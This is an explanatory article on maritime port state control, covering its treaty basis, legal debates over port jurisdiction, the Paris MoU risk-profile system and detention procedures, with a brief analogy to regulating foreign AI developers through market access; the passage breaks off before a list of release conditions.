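# Port state control: enforcing treaties through the markets ships enter, and whether it could work for AI

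## What is port state control, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Port state control is the inspection of foreign ships by the country whose port they enter, known as the port state. Its officers go aboard and check whether the ship, its equipment and its crew meet international rules on safety, pollution and working conditions. If they find serious faults, they can hold the ship until the owner fixes them, and a ship that keeps failing can lose access to every port in a region. International law gives the main responsibility for making a ship obey the rules to the flag state, the country where the owner registered the ship and whose flag it flies. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, calls port inspection a "second line of defence" in its guide *Port State Control*.

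The tanker *Erika* shows how tangled responsibility for a ship can get. It had a Maltese flag, an Italian manager, an Indian crew and a French charterer. On 12 December 1999 it broke in two in a gale about 45 miles off the French coast, carrying 30,844 tons of heavy fuel oil, and the oil fouled some 400 kilometres of beaches. Malta was legally responsible for making sure the ship was fit to sail. France could inspect it when it called at a French port, but could do little else about the state of its hull. Maltese inspectors had been aboard twice between 1991 and 1999, according to Özçayir (2008), in *The Use Of Port State Control In Maritime Industry*. Port officers from other countries did most of the official inspections, sixteen in the same years, but the *Erika* still sank with all its certificates valid, so port inspection is no guarantee of safety either.

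### Flags, and why owners shop for them

No state owns the high seas, so the law of the sea assigns each ship to one state, called the flag state, and expects that state to police it. Article 94 of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires the flag state to keep a register of its ships, have a qualified surveyor examine each ship before registration and at intervals afterwards, ensure that the officers are competent, and hold an inquiry after serious accidents.

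Each state decides which ships may fly its flag. Some accept only ships that their own citizens own. A register that accepts foreign-owned ships is called an open registry, or a flag of convenience by its critics. Panama, Liberia and Honduras built up large open registries after the Second World War by offering lower taxes and lighter regulation. Trade unions objected that safety and seafarers' conditions would suffer, but they failed to stop the practice, and open registries now hold more than 70 per cent of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage. The Law of the Sea Convention requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag, but states never agreed on what the phrase means. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea declined to treat a weak link as grounds for other states to challenge a registration.

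A register earns fees from the ships on it, and an owner who finds one flag too strict can move to another. The oil from a neglected tanker usually washes up on another country's coast. A state that polices its ships properly therefore pays for doing so but gets only a small part of the benefit.

Still, an open registry is not necessarily lax. Under the Paris MoU, 27 maritime authorities inspect ships together in the ports of Europe and Canada. Its annual report for 2025, *Port State Control*, gives three years of results for each flag. Officers detained ships of the Marshall Islands, a very large open registry, in 167 of 5,166 inspections, or about 3 per cent. They detained Cameroon's ships in 44 of 138, or about 32 per cent. Liberia and Panama, the unions' old targets, both appear among the better-performing flags.

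### The rules and the private surveyors

Two United Nations agencies write most of the rules. The IMO covers safety and pollution; it has 176 member states and 50 conventions and protocols, by the count of the trade outlet PortNews. The International Labour Organization (ILO), in which employers and unions sit alongside governments, covers the treatment of crews. Neither has a force of inspectors to send aboard ships. Four conventions do most of the work:

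- SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (1974), covers construction, fire protection, lifeboats and navigation equipment.
- MARPOL, the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (1973, modified in 1978), limits what ships may discharge, from oil and chemicals to garbage and exhaust gases.
- STCW, the International Convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers (1978), sets the qualifications of masters, officers and watchkeepers.
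- The Maritime Labour Convention (2006) deals with seafarers' contracts, wages, hours, accommodation and medical care.

By the end of 2008, nearly every flag state had promised to apply the main conventions. The parties to SOLAS accounted for 99 per cent of world tonnage, according to IMO figures that Özçayir reproduces, and the figures for MARPOL's rules on oil and for STCW were about as high. But some of these states had failed to write the rules into national law, or had given enforcement a low priority.

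Most flag states also delegate much of the checking, because few could keep surveyors in every harbour where their ships might need one. They authorise private bodies, called recognised organisations, to survey ships and issue certificates in their name. These are usually classification societies, firms of marine surveyors that certify the soundness of hulls and machinery. The shipowner chooses and pays the society.

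The case of the *San Marco* shows what that can lead to. The ship was an ageing bulk carrier that belonged to a string of companies, each of which owned one ship and existed mostly on paper. In May 1993 the Canadian Coast Guard detained it for serious defects in its structure, fire-fighting equipment and life-saving gear. Its insurer withdrew cover, and its classification society, Bureau Veritas, withdrew its class because the owner would not make repairs at once. That same month another society, the Hellenic Register, surveyed the ship, found it "in good condition and well-maintained", and issued clean certificates valid until 1995.

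The Coast Guard had no legal power to make the owner repair the *San Marco* in Canada, so in June it let the ship leave Vancouver under tow with nobody aboard. Soon after the ship left Canadian waters, the tow was cut, a helicopter put a crew on deck, and the *San Marco* returned to service. In November, off South Africa, it lost plating measuring 14 metres by 7 from both sides of its forward hold, along with all the cargo in that hold. South Africa detained it in Cape Town, and it went for scrap.

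Özçayir concludes that owners, classification societies, insurers and flag administrations all failed to do their jobs. That seems unfair to the insurer and Bureau Veritas, which both ended their involvement with the ship, but the owner needed only one surveyor to approve it. Port officers are supposed to be free of commercial pressure to approve ships. The Centre for International Law's *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (1982) bars them from having a commercial interest in the ship or the port and from working for the organisations that issue the certificates.

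### From The Hague to Paris

Organised port state control began as an effort to protect crews rather than to prevent oil pollution. In 1976 the ILO adopted Convention No. 147, on minimum standards in merchant ships, which allowed member states to inspect ships entering their ports. On 2 March 1978 the maritime authorities of eight North Sea states signed a memorandum in The Hague to put the convention into practice.

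Two weeks later the supertanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany and spilled 68 million gallons of crude oil, according to a Paris MoU timeline (2021). The spill made the Hague agreement, which was mainly about living and working conditions, look much too narrow. Ministers from fourteen European countries met in Paris in December 1980, with the European Commission, the IMO and the ILO also attending. At a second conference on 26 January 1982, the fourteen maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, which replaced the Hague agreement on 1 July 1982. Inspectors now checked ships against seven conventions covering safety and pollution as well as labour (Paris MoU, 2022).

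The power to inspect foreign ships existed long before 1982. The 1929 version of SOLAS already let port officials check a foreign ship's papers. Özçayir argues that in 1982 a group of states became willing to use the powers they already had, and to use them together.

Acting together matters because if one port detains rusty ships while another down the coast lets them in, their owners will switch to the second port. The first port will lose trade without making the sea any safer. The signatories knew this, and the preamble to the Centre for International Law text includes "the need to avoid distorting competition between ports". Common rules reduce the advantage of being the lenient port. A shared database also helps, since an officer in Genoa can look up what a colleague in Hamburg found last month and leave alone a ship that has just passed. France ran the database for the first decades,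 and the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), a European Union agency, has run it since 2011.

### Why a memorandum and not a treaty

In port state control, a memorandum of understanding is an administrative agreement between maritime authorities, the government offices that deal with shipping. States don't ratify it as they would a treaty. According to Özçayir, the countries drafting the Paris memorandum wanted practical results fast and knew that conventions take a long time to ratify and nearly as long to amend.

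The authorities gained an agreement they could amend quickly. Under the Centre for International Law text, a change to the main sections needs a two-thirds majority of the authorities present and voting. It counts as accepted after six months unless an authority objects, and takes effect 60 days later. Changes to the annexes, which contain most of the working detail, can be made by correspondence in three months. The 46th amendment took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the Paris MoU's *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*, so the authorities have made roughly one amendment a year since the start.

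The price is legal weakness, at least on paper. The preamble to the later Asia-Pacific agreement, the *Memorandum Of Understanding On Port State Control In The Asia-Pacific Region*, describes it as "not a legally binding document", and a member can leave on 60 days' notice. In practice this has mattered less than one might expect, because a memorandum creates no new standards for ships. Each authority enforces conventions that are in force and that its own state has joined, using powers it has under those conventions and under national law. (It also holds ships from states outside a convention to the same standards, under a rule known as no more favourable treatment.)

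The European Union kept the quick procedure and later added binding law. A directive made port state control compulsory for member states from 1996, and under its 2009 successor the Paris committee's decisions become binding on them, as EMSA's *Regional Memoranda of Understanding* explains.

### The other regions, and the scale today

Ships that European ports turned away could still trade elsewhere, and in 1986 the Paris ministers urged other regions to follow. Latin America was first, with the Viña del Mar agreement of 1992. Sixteen Asia-Pacific authorities signed the Tokyo Memorandum on 1 December 1993, and China and Vanuatu signed the following April. Agreements for the Caribbean, the Mediterranean, the Indian Ocean, West and Central Africa, the Black Sea and the Persian Gulf followed between 1996 and 2004. That makes nine regional arrangements, most of them modelled on the Paris Memorandum.

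Membership overlaps, and Canada belongs to both the Paris and the Tokyo arrangements. Some members also have interests as both port states and flag states. Panama and the Marshall Islands, which have huge open registries, are full members of the Tokyo arrangement, though they inspect few ships. The Marshall Islands inspected 12 in 2025, compared with China's 9,894.

The United States has never joined any of the regional arrangements. Its Coast Guard boards foreign ships under its own programme, and since 1994 it has chosen which ships to board based on the records of their owners, operators, classification societies and flags. It attends the Paris and Tokyo meetings as an observer. The systems are starting to share more of their data. With the agreements the IMO signed in July 2026, eight regional arrangements supply inspection results to its global database on updated terms.

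Port states now carry out tens of thousands of inspections a year. In the Paris region, officers made 16,474 inspections in 2025, about 45 a day. They found at least one fault in 9,879 of them, detained ships 688 times and imposed 19 bans, up from 15 the year before. Authorities in the Tokyo region made 35,546 inspections in 2025, the most in their history, and ordered 1,255 detentions, according to the Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*. They inspected 19,980 individual ships, about two-thirds of those that visited the region.

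Faults are therefore routine, but detention is fairly rare, at about one inspection in 24 in the Paris region and one in 28 in the Tokyo region. These rates don't represent the world fleet, because officers target riskier ships. Port inspectors also can't inspect ships that pass without calling at a port, which the heads of the Paris MoU now list among their concerns.

People who work on rules for artificial intelligence (AI) have become interested in port state control because AI seems to present a similar problem. A few private companies build the strongest AI models, and the states where they are based may regulate them lightly or stay out of international agreements that other states reach. But the companies want to sell abroad, and other states control access to their own markets. If a port can hold a ship to rules that its flag state neglects, perhaps a large market could do the same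 to a foreign AI developer. The comparison might fail because a cargo ship has to dock to earn its freight, which lets an inspector board it, whereas a company can run a dangerous model on its own computers at home without selling it to anybody.

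## What right does a port have over a ship whose state never joined the treaty?

Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, says that a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent. A state that hasn't joined MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, therefore has no duty under it to make its ships carry equipment that filters oil out of bilge water. Yet the Netherlands seems to enforce MARPOL against that state's ships anyway. If one docks in Rotterdam without the equipment, Dutch officers can hold it there until the owner fixes the problem.

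The treaty provides part of the answer by placing a duty on the port state. The 1978 protocol to SOLAS, the safety convention, requires parties to apply the rules to the ships of non-parties "as may be necessary to ensure that no more favourable treatment is given" (reproduced in a schedule to the Australian Government's *Navigation Act 1912*, 2008). The clause imposes no obligation on the flag state. The port state owes the duty to the other parties, who are assured that outsiders' ships will have no advantage in its ports.

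The Netherlands has a right over the ship because the ship is in Rotterdam. That right doesn't depend on the treaty, since two states can't give themselves power over a third by agreeing between themselves to use it.

### Why entering a port changes the ship's position

A port is part of its state's territory, and a foreign merchant ship has no general right to enter. Lawyers once disagreed about this, but *Port-state Jurisdiction, Extraterritoriality and the Protection of Global Commons* (Kopela, 2016) finds general agreement today that a state may deny or regulate access to its ports. *Port State Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert and Ringbom, 2016) explains that a state that may turn a ship away may also take milder measures, such as letting it in on conditions, inspecting it to see whether it meets them, and possibly starting legal proceedings if it doesn't.

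McDorman, a law-of-the-sea scholar whom Kopela quotes, compares a ship in port to a foreigner on holiday. A tourist whose own country has no smoking ban must still obey one in a restaurant abroad, and nobody thinks this imposes a treaty on the tourist's government.

The comparison with a tourist works only if the ship's visit is voluntary. Part XII of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, *Protection and Preservation of the Marine Environment*, gives port states powers over a vessel that is "voluntarily within a port", which excludes a ship driven in by a storm or a breakdown. Commercial pressure doesn't make a visit involuntary. An owner who accepts a contract to deliver cargo to Rotterdam has chosen to send the ship there, even if no other customer was available that week.

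The convention mostly builds on this right rather than creating it. Article 25(2) lets a coastal state take the steps needed to stop a ship bound for one of its ports from breaking the conditions of entry, so the authorities can act before the ship docks. Article 211(3) assumes that states set anti-pollution conditions for entry, and obliges them to publish those conditions and send them to the IMO. When several states adopt identical conditions, flag states must also require their captains to say, on request, whether they are heading for a port in one of those states and whether the ship complies.

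Kopela also reads Article 211 as allowing a port to demand more than the IMO does. The article's paragraph on the exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea that reaches up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, limits the coastal state to generally accepted international rules, but the paragraph on ports has no such wording.

### What officers may do on board

Inspectors also rely on narrower rules, and the basic one is regulation 19 of SOLAS chapter I. It lets an officer check that a ship's certificates are valid. The officer must accept valid certificates unless there are clear grounds for believing that the ship or its equipment does not substantially match them. If there are such grounds, or if a certificate has expired, the officer must stop the ship from sailing until it can go to sea, or to a repair yard, without endangering the ship or the people aboard. The officer must then notify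 the flag state's consul in writing.

States copy this into their own law. Saint Lucia's version (Attorney General's Chambers, *Revised Laws of Saint Lucia*, 2023) also requires written notice to the surveyors or recognised organisations that issued the certificates. The IMO lists further control provisions in MARPOL, STCW and the conventions on tonnage measurement, anti-fouling paint and ballast water.

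The Law of the Sea Convention adds a duty to detain some ships that threaten the marine environment. Under Article 219, a port state that finds such a threat because a ship breaches international seaworthiness rules must, as far as practicable, keep it from sailing. The state may let the ship go to the nearest suitable repair yard, and it must let the voyage continue as soon as the owner has removed the cause of the breach. In pollution investigations, Article 226 requires officers to examine the ship's documents first. They may physically inspect the ship only if they have clear grounds to doubt the papers, if the papers aren't enough to verify a suspected violation, or if the ship carries no valid certificates.

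A non-party's ship may have no certificates that the port's officer is obliged to accept. SOLAS reserves its privileges for ships with valid certificates, and a flag state outside a convention can't issue certificates as a party to it. Kopela notes that the EU's 2009 directive on port state control requires "substantial compliance" with the convention before such a ship sails. So a non-party's ship can easily face a harder inspection than a member's ship with valid certificates, although the clause itself requires only that the inspection be no easier.

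Article 5(4) of MARPOL has almost the same wording as the clause in the SOLAS protocol. Article V(7) of the Maritime Labour Convention requires members to ensure that ships of states that have not ratified it do not receive more favourable treatment than ships of states that have.

These clauses matter most while a convention is new. The SOLAS protocol could enter into force once fifteen states with half of the world's merchant tonnage had joined, so up to half of the world's shipping might have been outside it at first. Every new safety rule would then have given owners a reason to move to a non-party flag. Under the clause, an owner who does so escapes the rule only on voyages between ports that don't apply it. Today the SOLAS clause has little effect, since nearly every flag state has joined.

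### When a port goes too far

Certificates would be worthless if inspectors could doubt any of them at will, so the IMO's procedures for port state control define the "clear grounds" for doing so. The definition, which the maritime data company RISK4SEA reproduces, covers evidence that the ship, its equipment or its crew fall substantially short of the conventions. It also covers a master or crew who don't know the essential procedures for safety or for preventing pollution. A ship with perfect papers can still face a full inspection if its crew can't manage a fire drill. The IMO Assembly adopted the latest edition of the procedures in late 2025, according to the Bahamas Maritime Authority's *IMO Procedures for Port State Control 2025* (2026).

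Holding a ship costs its owner money every day, and the treaties give the owner a claim if the port was wrong to hold it. South Africa's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act, 1986* reproduces Article 7 of MARPOL, which requires states to make all possible efforts to avoid undue delay and entitles a ship that suffers it to compensation for its losses. Article 232 of the Law of the Sea Convention makes states liable for enforcement measures against pollution that are unlawful or exceed what the available information reasonably required. It also requires them to let owners sue in their courts.

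How much this protects a shipowner depends on national law. Under British regulations, an arbitrator must award compensation if the owner shows both that the matter the inspector complained of was not a valid basis for the inspector's opinion and that there were no reasonable grounds for the detention notice. The state therefore pays nothing when an inspector makes a reasonable mistake. The UK Government's July 2025 *Draft Merchant Shipping Port State Control Regulations* keep the rights to appeal, arbitration and compensation.

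Article 227 also forbids port states to discriminate "in form or in fact" against the ships of any other state. This is harder to police, because most old ships have some fault that an officer could cite, and each detention may look proper on its own. In July 2026 the IMO Council heard a complaint that inspectors had singled out Panama's ships during a trade dispute. InterManager's *IMO Council 137th Session* (2026) reports that Panamanian vessels accounted for more than half of the detentions in the Tokyo region in a single month, while other flags on the same routes had far fewer. Panama has one of the world's largest registers, so a high count proves little by itself, but the comparison with ships on the same routes is stronger evidence.

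Port states can also ignore their own duties. In April 2020 a Russian seafarer on a cargo ship had a stroke, and the port state, citing COVID-19, refused to let him ashore for treatment. It told the captain to try another port more than 600 kilometres away. At the worst point of the pandemic, about 600,000 seafarers were stuck at sea. LeClercq, in *Outsourcing Enforcement* (2022), uses the stroke case to argue that the Maritime Labour Convention relies on port states as enforcers but has no body to enforce the law against them. This is a fair criticism of a system that gives port states so much power. LeClercq wants international organisations to have mandatory courts or tribunals for such breaches.

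### Pollution on the high seas

The faults discussed so far are ones that an officer can find in port. A ship that lacked a lifeboat in mid-ocean still lacks it in Rotterdam, so a Dutch rule against sailing without one applies to something on Dutch territory. That makes it fairly easy to justify applying an agreed standard to a non-party's ship. Punishing a captain for something that happened a thousand miles away needs more justification.

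Lawyers distinguish enforcement jurisdiction, the power to act against someone, for instance by boarding or detaining a ship, from prescriptive jurisdiction, the power to make the rule. A port state always enforces on its own territory, but it may enforce only rules that it had the authority to make. Kopela insists that although enforcement is easy when a ship is in port, the ship's presence there does not make it lawful.

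Article 218 of the Law of the Sea Convention supplies the missing authority for one kind of offence. Suppose a tanker illegally discharges oily water in the middle of the Atlantic and then calls at Brest. France may investigate and prosecute, even though the oil never came near French waters. The limits are tight:

- The discharge must break international rules. A breach of French law alone is not enough.
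- If it happened in another state's waters, France needs a request from that state, from the flag state or from a state that the discharge damaged or threatened. It can do without one only if the pollution has reached its own waters or is likely to.
- The flag state can generally take the case over by starting its own proceedings within six months, unless the case involves major damage to the coastal state or the flag state has repeatedly failed to enforce the rules.
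- For violations on the high seas, the court may impose only fines.

This power was an innovation of the convention, but port states have hardly used it. Ryngaert and Ringbom blame the incentives. The port state would pay for the investigation and trial, other states would get most of the benefit, and ships might start to avoid its harbours. A 2005 EU directive does at least oblige member states to inspect ships they suspect of a discharge on the high seas.

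States have found an easier way to act against the same conduct. Ships must keep an oil record book, a log of what they do with their oil and oily waste. A captain who has discharged oil illegally has probably falsified the book, and presenting a false book to a port officer is an offence committed in port. Fisheries officers similarly pursue false declarations about where a catch came from.

The EU has applied this approach broadly. A 2015 regulation requires ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnage to monitor their carbon dioxide emissions on voyages to and from EU ports, including the parts on the high seas. The offence is failing to report, and persistent offenders can, as a last resort, be banned from all EU ports. Kopela found no legal challenges or public protests against such reporting rules.

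### A port's own, stricter rules

A port state can also demand something that no international rule requires. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, the US Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The act required new tankers trading to the United States to have double hulls, with a second skin between the cargo and the sea. It also set dates by which older single-hull tankers had to stop calling there. It applied to foreign ships as well as American ones. The United States had argued for double bottoms at IMO conferences in 1973 and 1978 but failed to persuade the other members.

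In 1992 the IMO amended MARPOL to require double hulls, or an equivalent design, on new tankers everywhere. After the *Erika* was wrecked in 1999 and the *Prestige*, a single-hull tanker, broke up off Spain in 2002, the EU decided to phase out single-hull tankers faster than MARPOL required. It adopted the final version of the rules in July 2003, and the IMO endorsed them that December by amending MARPOL again.

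So American rules differed from international ones for less than two years, and European rules for about five months. Other coastal states had good reason to follow them, since tankers that could no longer trade to America or Europe were likely to go elsewhere. Ryngaert and Ringbom observe that states sometimes adopt such measures to push the rest of the world towards a common rule. They add that this works for ports with large markets, because shipowners can't easily do without those ports.

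A rule about a ship's hull is easier to defend in law than a rule about its behaviour, because the hull doesn't change during the voyage. A single-hull tanker still breaches the rule when it reaches the quay, so the breach takes place in port. But these rules were meant mainly to change which ships sailed past the coast, rather than to protect harbours, and a rule about construction affects a ship wherever it sails.

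### How far may a port reach?

The *Lotus* judgment of 1927 favours the ports, because the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may apply its laws to events abroad unless a rule of international law forbids it. Most scholars now ask instead what link the state has to the conduct. Kopela, drawing on the lawyers Lowe and Staker, asks whether a state could redefine any offence as the crime of entering port after having done something elsewhere. If it could, the requirement of a link would mean nothing. Lowe and Staker see no clear theoretical answer, and fall back on common sense and the reactions of other states.

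New Zealand's Court of Appeal rejected one such move in 1998. A skipper named Sellers had taken his boat, the *Nimbus*, out of a New Zealand port without clearance. The maritime authority had denied it because the boat lacked a radio and an emergency location beacon, which national but not international rules required. The court ruled for Sellers, holding that a port state has no general power to impose its own equipment rules on foreign ships if those rules would take effect on the high seas.

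Several scholars think the court got this wrong. Marten argues that the breach happened in port, and Churchill and Lowe treat the power to hold a ship until it has clearance as part of sovereignty over the harbour. Ringbom also rejects the judgment's reasoning but doubts that a port may force a ship to install equipment that no international rule requires. In 2006 a Swedish appeal court reached a different result, accepting that the port of Helsingborg could set its own standards to cut nitrogen oxide emissions from ferries. The two outcomes are easier to reconcile than they look, because the ferries polluted Helsingborg's air every day, whereas the beacon on the *Nimbus* would have mattered only after the boat had left.

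A port's right to act also depends on the type of sanction. Molenaar, discussed by Kopela and by Ryngaert and Ringbom, distinguishes punishing a ship from withholding something it had no right to. A fine or an arrest is a punishment and needs a firm basis in jurisdiction. Refusing entry only withholds a benefit, so it is easier to justify. Ryngaert and Ringbom call this a paradox, since a ban from every EU port will usually hurt an owner far more than a fine. For a state with rules stricter than the IMO's, turning a ship away is legally safer than letting it in and detaining it.

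Kopela disagrees with Ryngaert and Ringbom less about results than about what should restrain port states. Kopela would still require a jurisdictional link, but would let a concern that all states share, such as the health of the oceans, help establish it. Doubtful cases would then depend on how a state frames the offence and whether other states protest. Ryngaert and Ringbom think that lawyers have stretched the idea of territory so far that it no longer restrains port states much. They would rely on a reasonableness test that weighs the interests of the port, the flag state and the owner, though they concede that states will interpret it in their own favour. They also tolerate self-interest, since a powerful port state that protects its own coast may protect other coasts too. Double-hull rules did this, but the same tolerance would cover a port state that uses safety rules to favour its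 own shipping companies, unless a court stops it.

### Promises that weaken the right to refuse entry

All of this assumes that the port state is free to refuse entry. Serdy (2016), in *The shaky foundations of the FAO Port State Measures Agreement*, argues that many states have given up that freedom by treaty. Some signed old bilateral treaties that promised each side's ships access to the other's ports, and others joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members owe each other freedom of transit for goods and ships on their way elsewhere. The agreement, which the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) sponsored to combat illegal fishing, preserves its parties' right to deny entry "in accordance with international law", but it doesn't restore that right to a party that has already given it up.

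Two fishing disputes came close to testing the point, but the parties settled both before any ruling. In the first, Chile closed its ports to Spanish boats that caught swordfish on the high seas off its coast, and the European Community complained to the WTO. Years later the EU closed its own ports to herring and mackerel boats from the Faroe Islands, and Denmark complained on the islands' behalf. The EU opposed port closures in the first dispute and defended them in the second, and according to Serdy it got favourable terms both times. Serdy suspects that market power decided the outcomes and that the law had little to do with them.

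WTO trade rules have exceptions. Ryngaert and Ringbom report that both Churchill and Serdy expect Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which excuses measures to protect life, health or exhaustible natural resources, to cover many port restrictions that would otherwise break the agreement. A state has the best chance of relying on Article XX if it isn't sheltering its own industry and is carrying out a multilateral agreement, or at least tried to get one before acting alone. Detaining a ship for breaches of SOLAS or MARPOL fits these conditions well. The American double-hull rule also has a decent case, given the failed attempts to reach a multilateral agreement in the 1970s.

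Article XX does not apply to bilateral treaties, so they need a different reply. A state that promises by treaty to admit a ship does not normally promise to exempt it from local law once it arrives, so the state could still inspect the ship and detain it under the conventions. It would have more trouble justifying a ban, or an entry condition stricter than the international rules, since both depend on its freedom to refuse entry.

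## How are ships chosen, inspected, detained and banned?

A port state may board any foreign merchant ship in its harbour, but it doesn't have enough officers to board them all. The Paris authorities choose ships using a points system called the ship risk profile, which determines how often and how thoroughly officers inspect each ship.

Suppose a bulk carrier called the *Calder* arrives in Antwerp in November 2026. The ship is invented, but the rules and flag ratings in this example are real. The *Calder* is 18 years old, with a keel laid in 2008, and flies the flag of Vanuatu. The company that runs it and the classification society that certifies it both have medium ratings. Spanish officers detained it once, in May 2025.

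The Danish Maritime Authority's *Ship risk profile* and a presentation by the UK P&I Club, a mutual insurer of shipowners, describe the points system in the same way:

| Criterion | Points | The *Calder* |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, gas or oil tanker, bulk carrier or passenger ship | 2 | 2 |
| More than 12 years old | 1 | 1 |
| Flag on the Black List: 1 point if rated medium risk, 2 if rated worse | 1 or 2 | 2 |
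| Recognised organisation with low or very low performance | 1 | 0 |
| Company with low or very low performance | 2 | 0 |
| Two or more detentions in the past 36 months | 1 | 0 |
| Total | at most 9 | 5 |

The *Calder* has five points, which makes it high risk before anyone inspects its hull. Two of those points come from its Vanuatu flag, because the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* rates Vanuatu "medium to high risk" on the Black List, the yearly list of flags whose ships officers detain unusually often. The same ship would have four points and count as standard risk under Togo's flag, which is one band better, and would have three points under Liberia's.

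Only one of the nine possible points depends on the ship's own record in port. According to the Paris MoU's *Ship Risk Profile*, the company's rating comes from the deficiencies and detentions of its whole fleet, and the database recalculates every profile overnight. If officers in Naples detain another ship run by the same company, the *Calder* could have two more points by morning.

The points a ship gets for its type don't match detention rates very well. A gas carrier gets two points and a general cargo ship gets none, but in 2025, 1.4 per cent of inspections of gas carriers ended in detention, compared with 6.8 per cent for general cargo ships. Bulk carriers, at 5.4 per cent, were also above the average of 4.2 per cent. The points make more sense as a measure of how much harm an accident could do.

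To be low risk, a ship must meet every one of several conditions. Its flag must be on the White List and have been through an IMO audit. It needs a high-performing company and a high-performing recognised organisation that the EU also recognises. In the past 36 months it must have had at least one inspection, no detentions and never more than five deficiencies in one inspection. Type and age don't matter, so an old bulk carrier can be low risk if its owner runs it well. Ships from small registers can't qualify for the White List, because a flag needs 30 inspections to be listed at all. Kuwait, for example, has had the audit and its ships had no detentions from 2023 to 2025, but they had only 26 inspections. Every ship that is neither high nor low risk is standard risk.

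### When an inspection falls due

The Paris MoU's *Selection scheme* gives each profile a window, which opens and closes a set time after the ship's last inspection anywhere in the region:

- High risk: 5 to 6 months.
- Standard risk: 10 to 12 months.
- Low risk: 24 to 36 months.

Officers may inspect a ship while its window is open (Priority II) and must inspect it once the window has closed (Priority I). The time to the next window is counted from the ship's last inspection, whatever type it was. The *Calder* was last inspected in April 2026, seven months ago, so its window has closed and officers in Antwerp must inspect it.

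Some events can prompt an inspection before a ship is next due for one. The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2009/16/EC* (2024) lists events that make an inspection compulsory, including a collision or grounding on the way to port, the loss of class for safety reasons and an accusation of illegal discharge. After other events, such as a complaint from a crew member or a pilot's report that something looks wrong, officers decide whether to inspect.

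Even so, a ship that is due for inspection can sail without one. The Paris authorities divide the region's work into annual shares, and some ports receive more Priority I ships than their share. The 2024 directive lets an EU state miss up to 10 per cent of the Priority I ships that call, or up to 40 per cent if more call than its share and it completes that share. A state can also postpone an inspection for up to 15 days if the ship will return, or if the next port agrees to take over. States must give preference to ships that rarely visit the EU. This is sensible, since a ship that calls often, such as a ferry, can be inspected on a later visit.

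### The visit

Officers carry out one of three types of inspection. The UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, in *MSN 1832 (M) Amendment 2 The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations* (2025), describes them in plain terms:

- In an **initial inspection**, officers check the certificates, confirm that the crew has fixed the faults found last time, and walk round the ship. They look at the bridge, deck, engine room, galley, living quarters and steering gear, and at the holds if they can get in.
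- A **more detailed inspection** examines the construction, equipment, crew or working practices in depth. Officers need clear grounds for it, as the IMO's procedures define them.
- An **expanded inspection** covers a fixed list of areas whether or not anything looks wrong. In Britain the ship must stay in port until it is finished.

If one of the special events described above prompted the visit, officers carry out at least a more detailed inspection, even without clear grounds, according to the Paris MoU's *Annex 9 Inspection Type and Clear Grounds* (2016). The 2024 directive also requires a more detailed inspection if a ship's flag state has not joined one of the conventions, other than three on liability and wrecks.

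The *Calder* gets an expanded inspection because it is high risk, but it would get one under any risk profile because the same annex prescribes them for all tankers, bulk carriers and passenger ships more than 12 years old. If the owner moved it to Liberia's register, officers would inspect it half as often, but the inspections would still be expanded.

The Paris committee issues detailed instructions on how to inspect, but they don't bind the officer. The Paris MoU's *General Principles to Be Applied in a PSC Inspection* (2025) leaves the scope of the inspection and the decisions during it to the officer's professional judgement. Two officers could therefore treat the same rusty hatch differently, so the committee runs joint training to reduce such differences.

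### From a fault to a detention

Officers record every deficiency with a code for the faulty item and another for what must happen next. The Paris MoU's *Detention and Action Taken* (2026) lists the action codes, of which these are the most useful for following a ship:

| Code | Action |
|---|---|
| 10 | The crew has fixed the fault and an officer has checked the repair |
| 15 | The crew must fix it at the next port |
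| 16 | The crew must fix it within 14 days |
| 17 | The crew must fix it before departure |
| 21 | The company must correct its safety management within three months |
| 46 | The ship must go to an agreed repair port |
| 65 | The crew must stop an operation that the officer saw |

Suppose the officers in Antwerp find a broken lamp in a store room, a fire door that doesn't close and an emergency generator that won't start. They might give the lamp code 16 and the fire door code 17. Under code 17 the master is responsible for the repair, and nobody has to come back to check it. The generator is different because officers also mark it as a ground for detention.

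The main test for detention is whether a fault is serious enough that an officer must return to check the repair before the ship sails. Officers apply this test by asking fourteen questions about the ship, its papers and its crew, such as whether the crew could fight a fire, abandon ship quickly, keep the engine and steering working and avoid polluting the sea throughout the coming voyage. If any answer is no, they must strongly consider detention. Several lesser faults together can also justify detention.

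The guidance gives dozens of examples of detainable faults, including broken steering gear, badly decayed lifeboats, overloading and a pipe that lets oily water bypass the filter. Officers may also detain a ship for faults that aren't on the list, except under STCW, the convention on crew qualifications and watchkeeping, where the listed grounds are the only ones. Some serious faults don't call for detention. For example, if the system that keeps a tanker's cargo tanks free of explosive gas fails, officers can stop the crew from handling cargo instead.

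In 2025, officers in the Paris region recorded 51,797 deficiencies, of which 1,609 involved fire doors. About one in eleven deficiencies (4,744) were detainable. That is an average of nearly seven for each of the year's 688 detentions.

Officers also ask why the faults arose. The International Safety Management (ISM) Code, part of SOLAS, requires each shipping company to have a working system for maintenance and emergencies. If the faults on the *Calder* suggest that its company's system has seriously failed, the officers can record that as a detainable deficiency too. The flag state must then audit the system before the ship leaves.

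### Release, repair and appeal

The simplest way out of detention is to repair the generator in Antwerp. An officer then checks the repair and lifts the detention. Under British rules, the owner pays for the inspection and any return visits.

Antwerp may lack the right parts or a free dock, in which case the officers can let the *Calder* sail to a repair yard elsewhere. Part of the *San Marco*'s story in 1993 was that Canada let a detained ship leave under tow and lost control of it. The conditions in the Paris MoU's *Refusal of Access (Banning) Procedure and Notification Checklist* (2020) make that harder to repeat:

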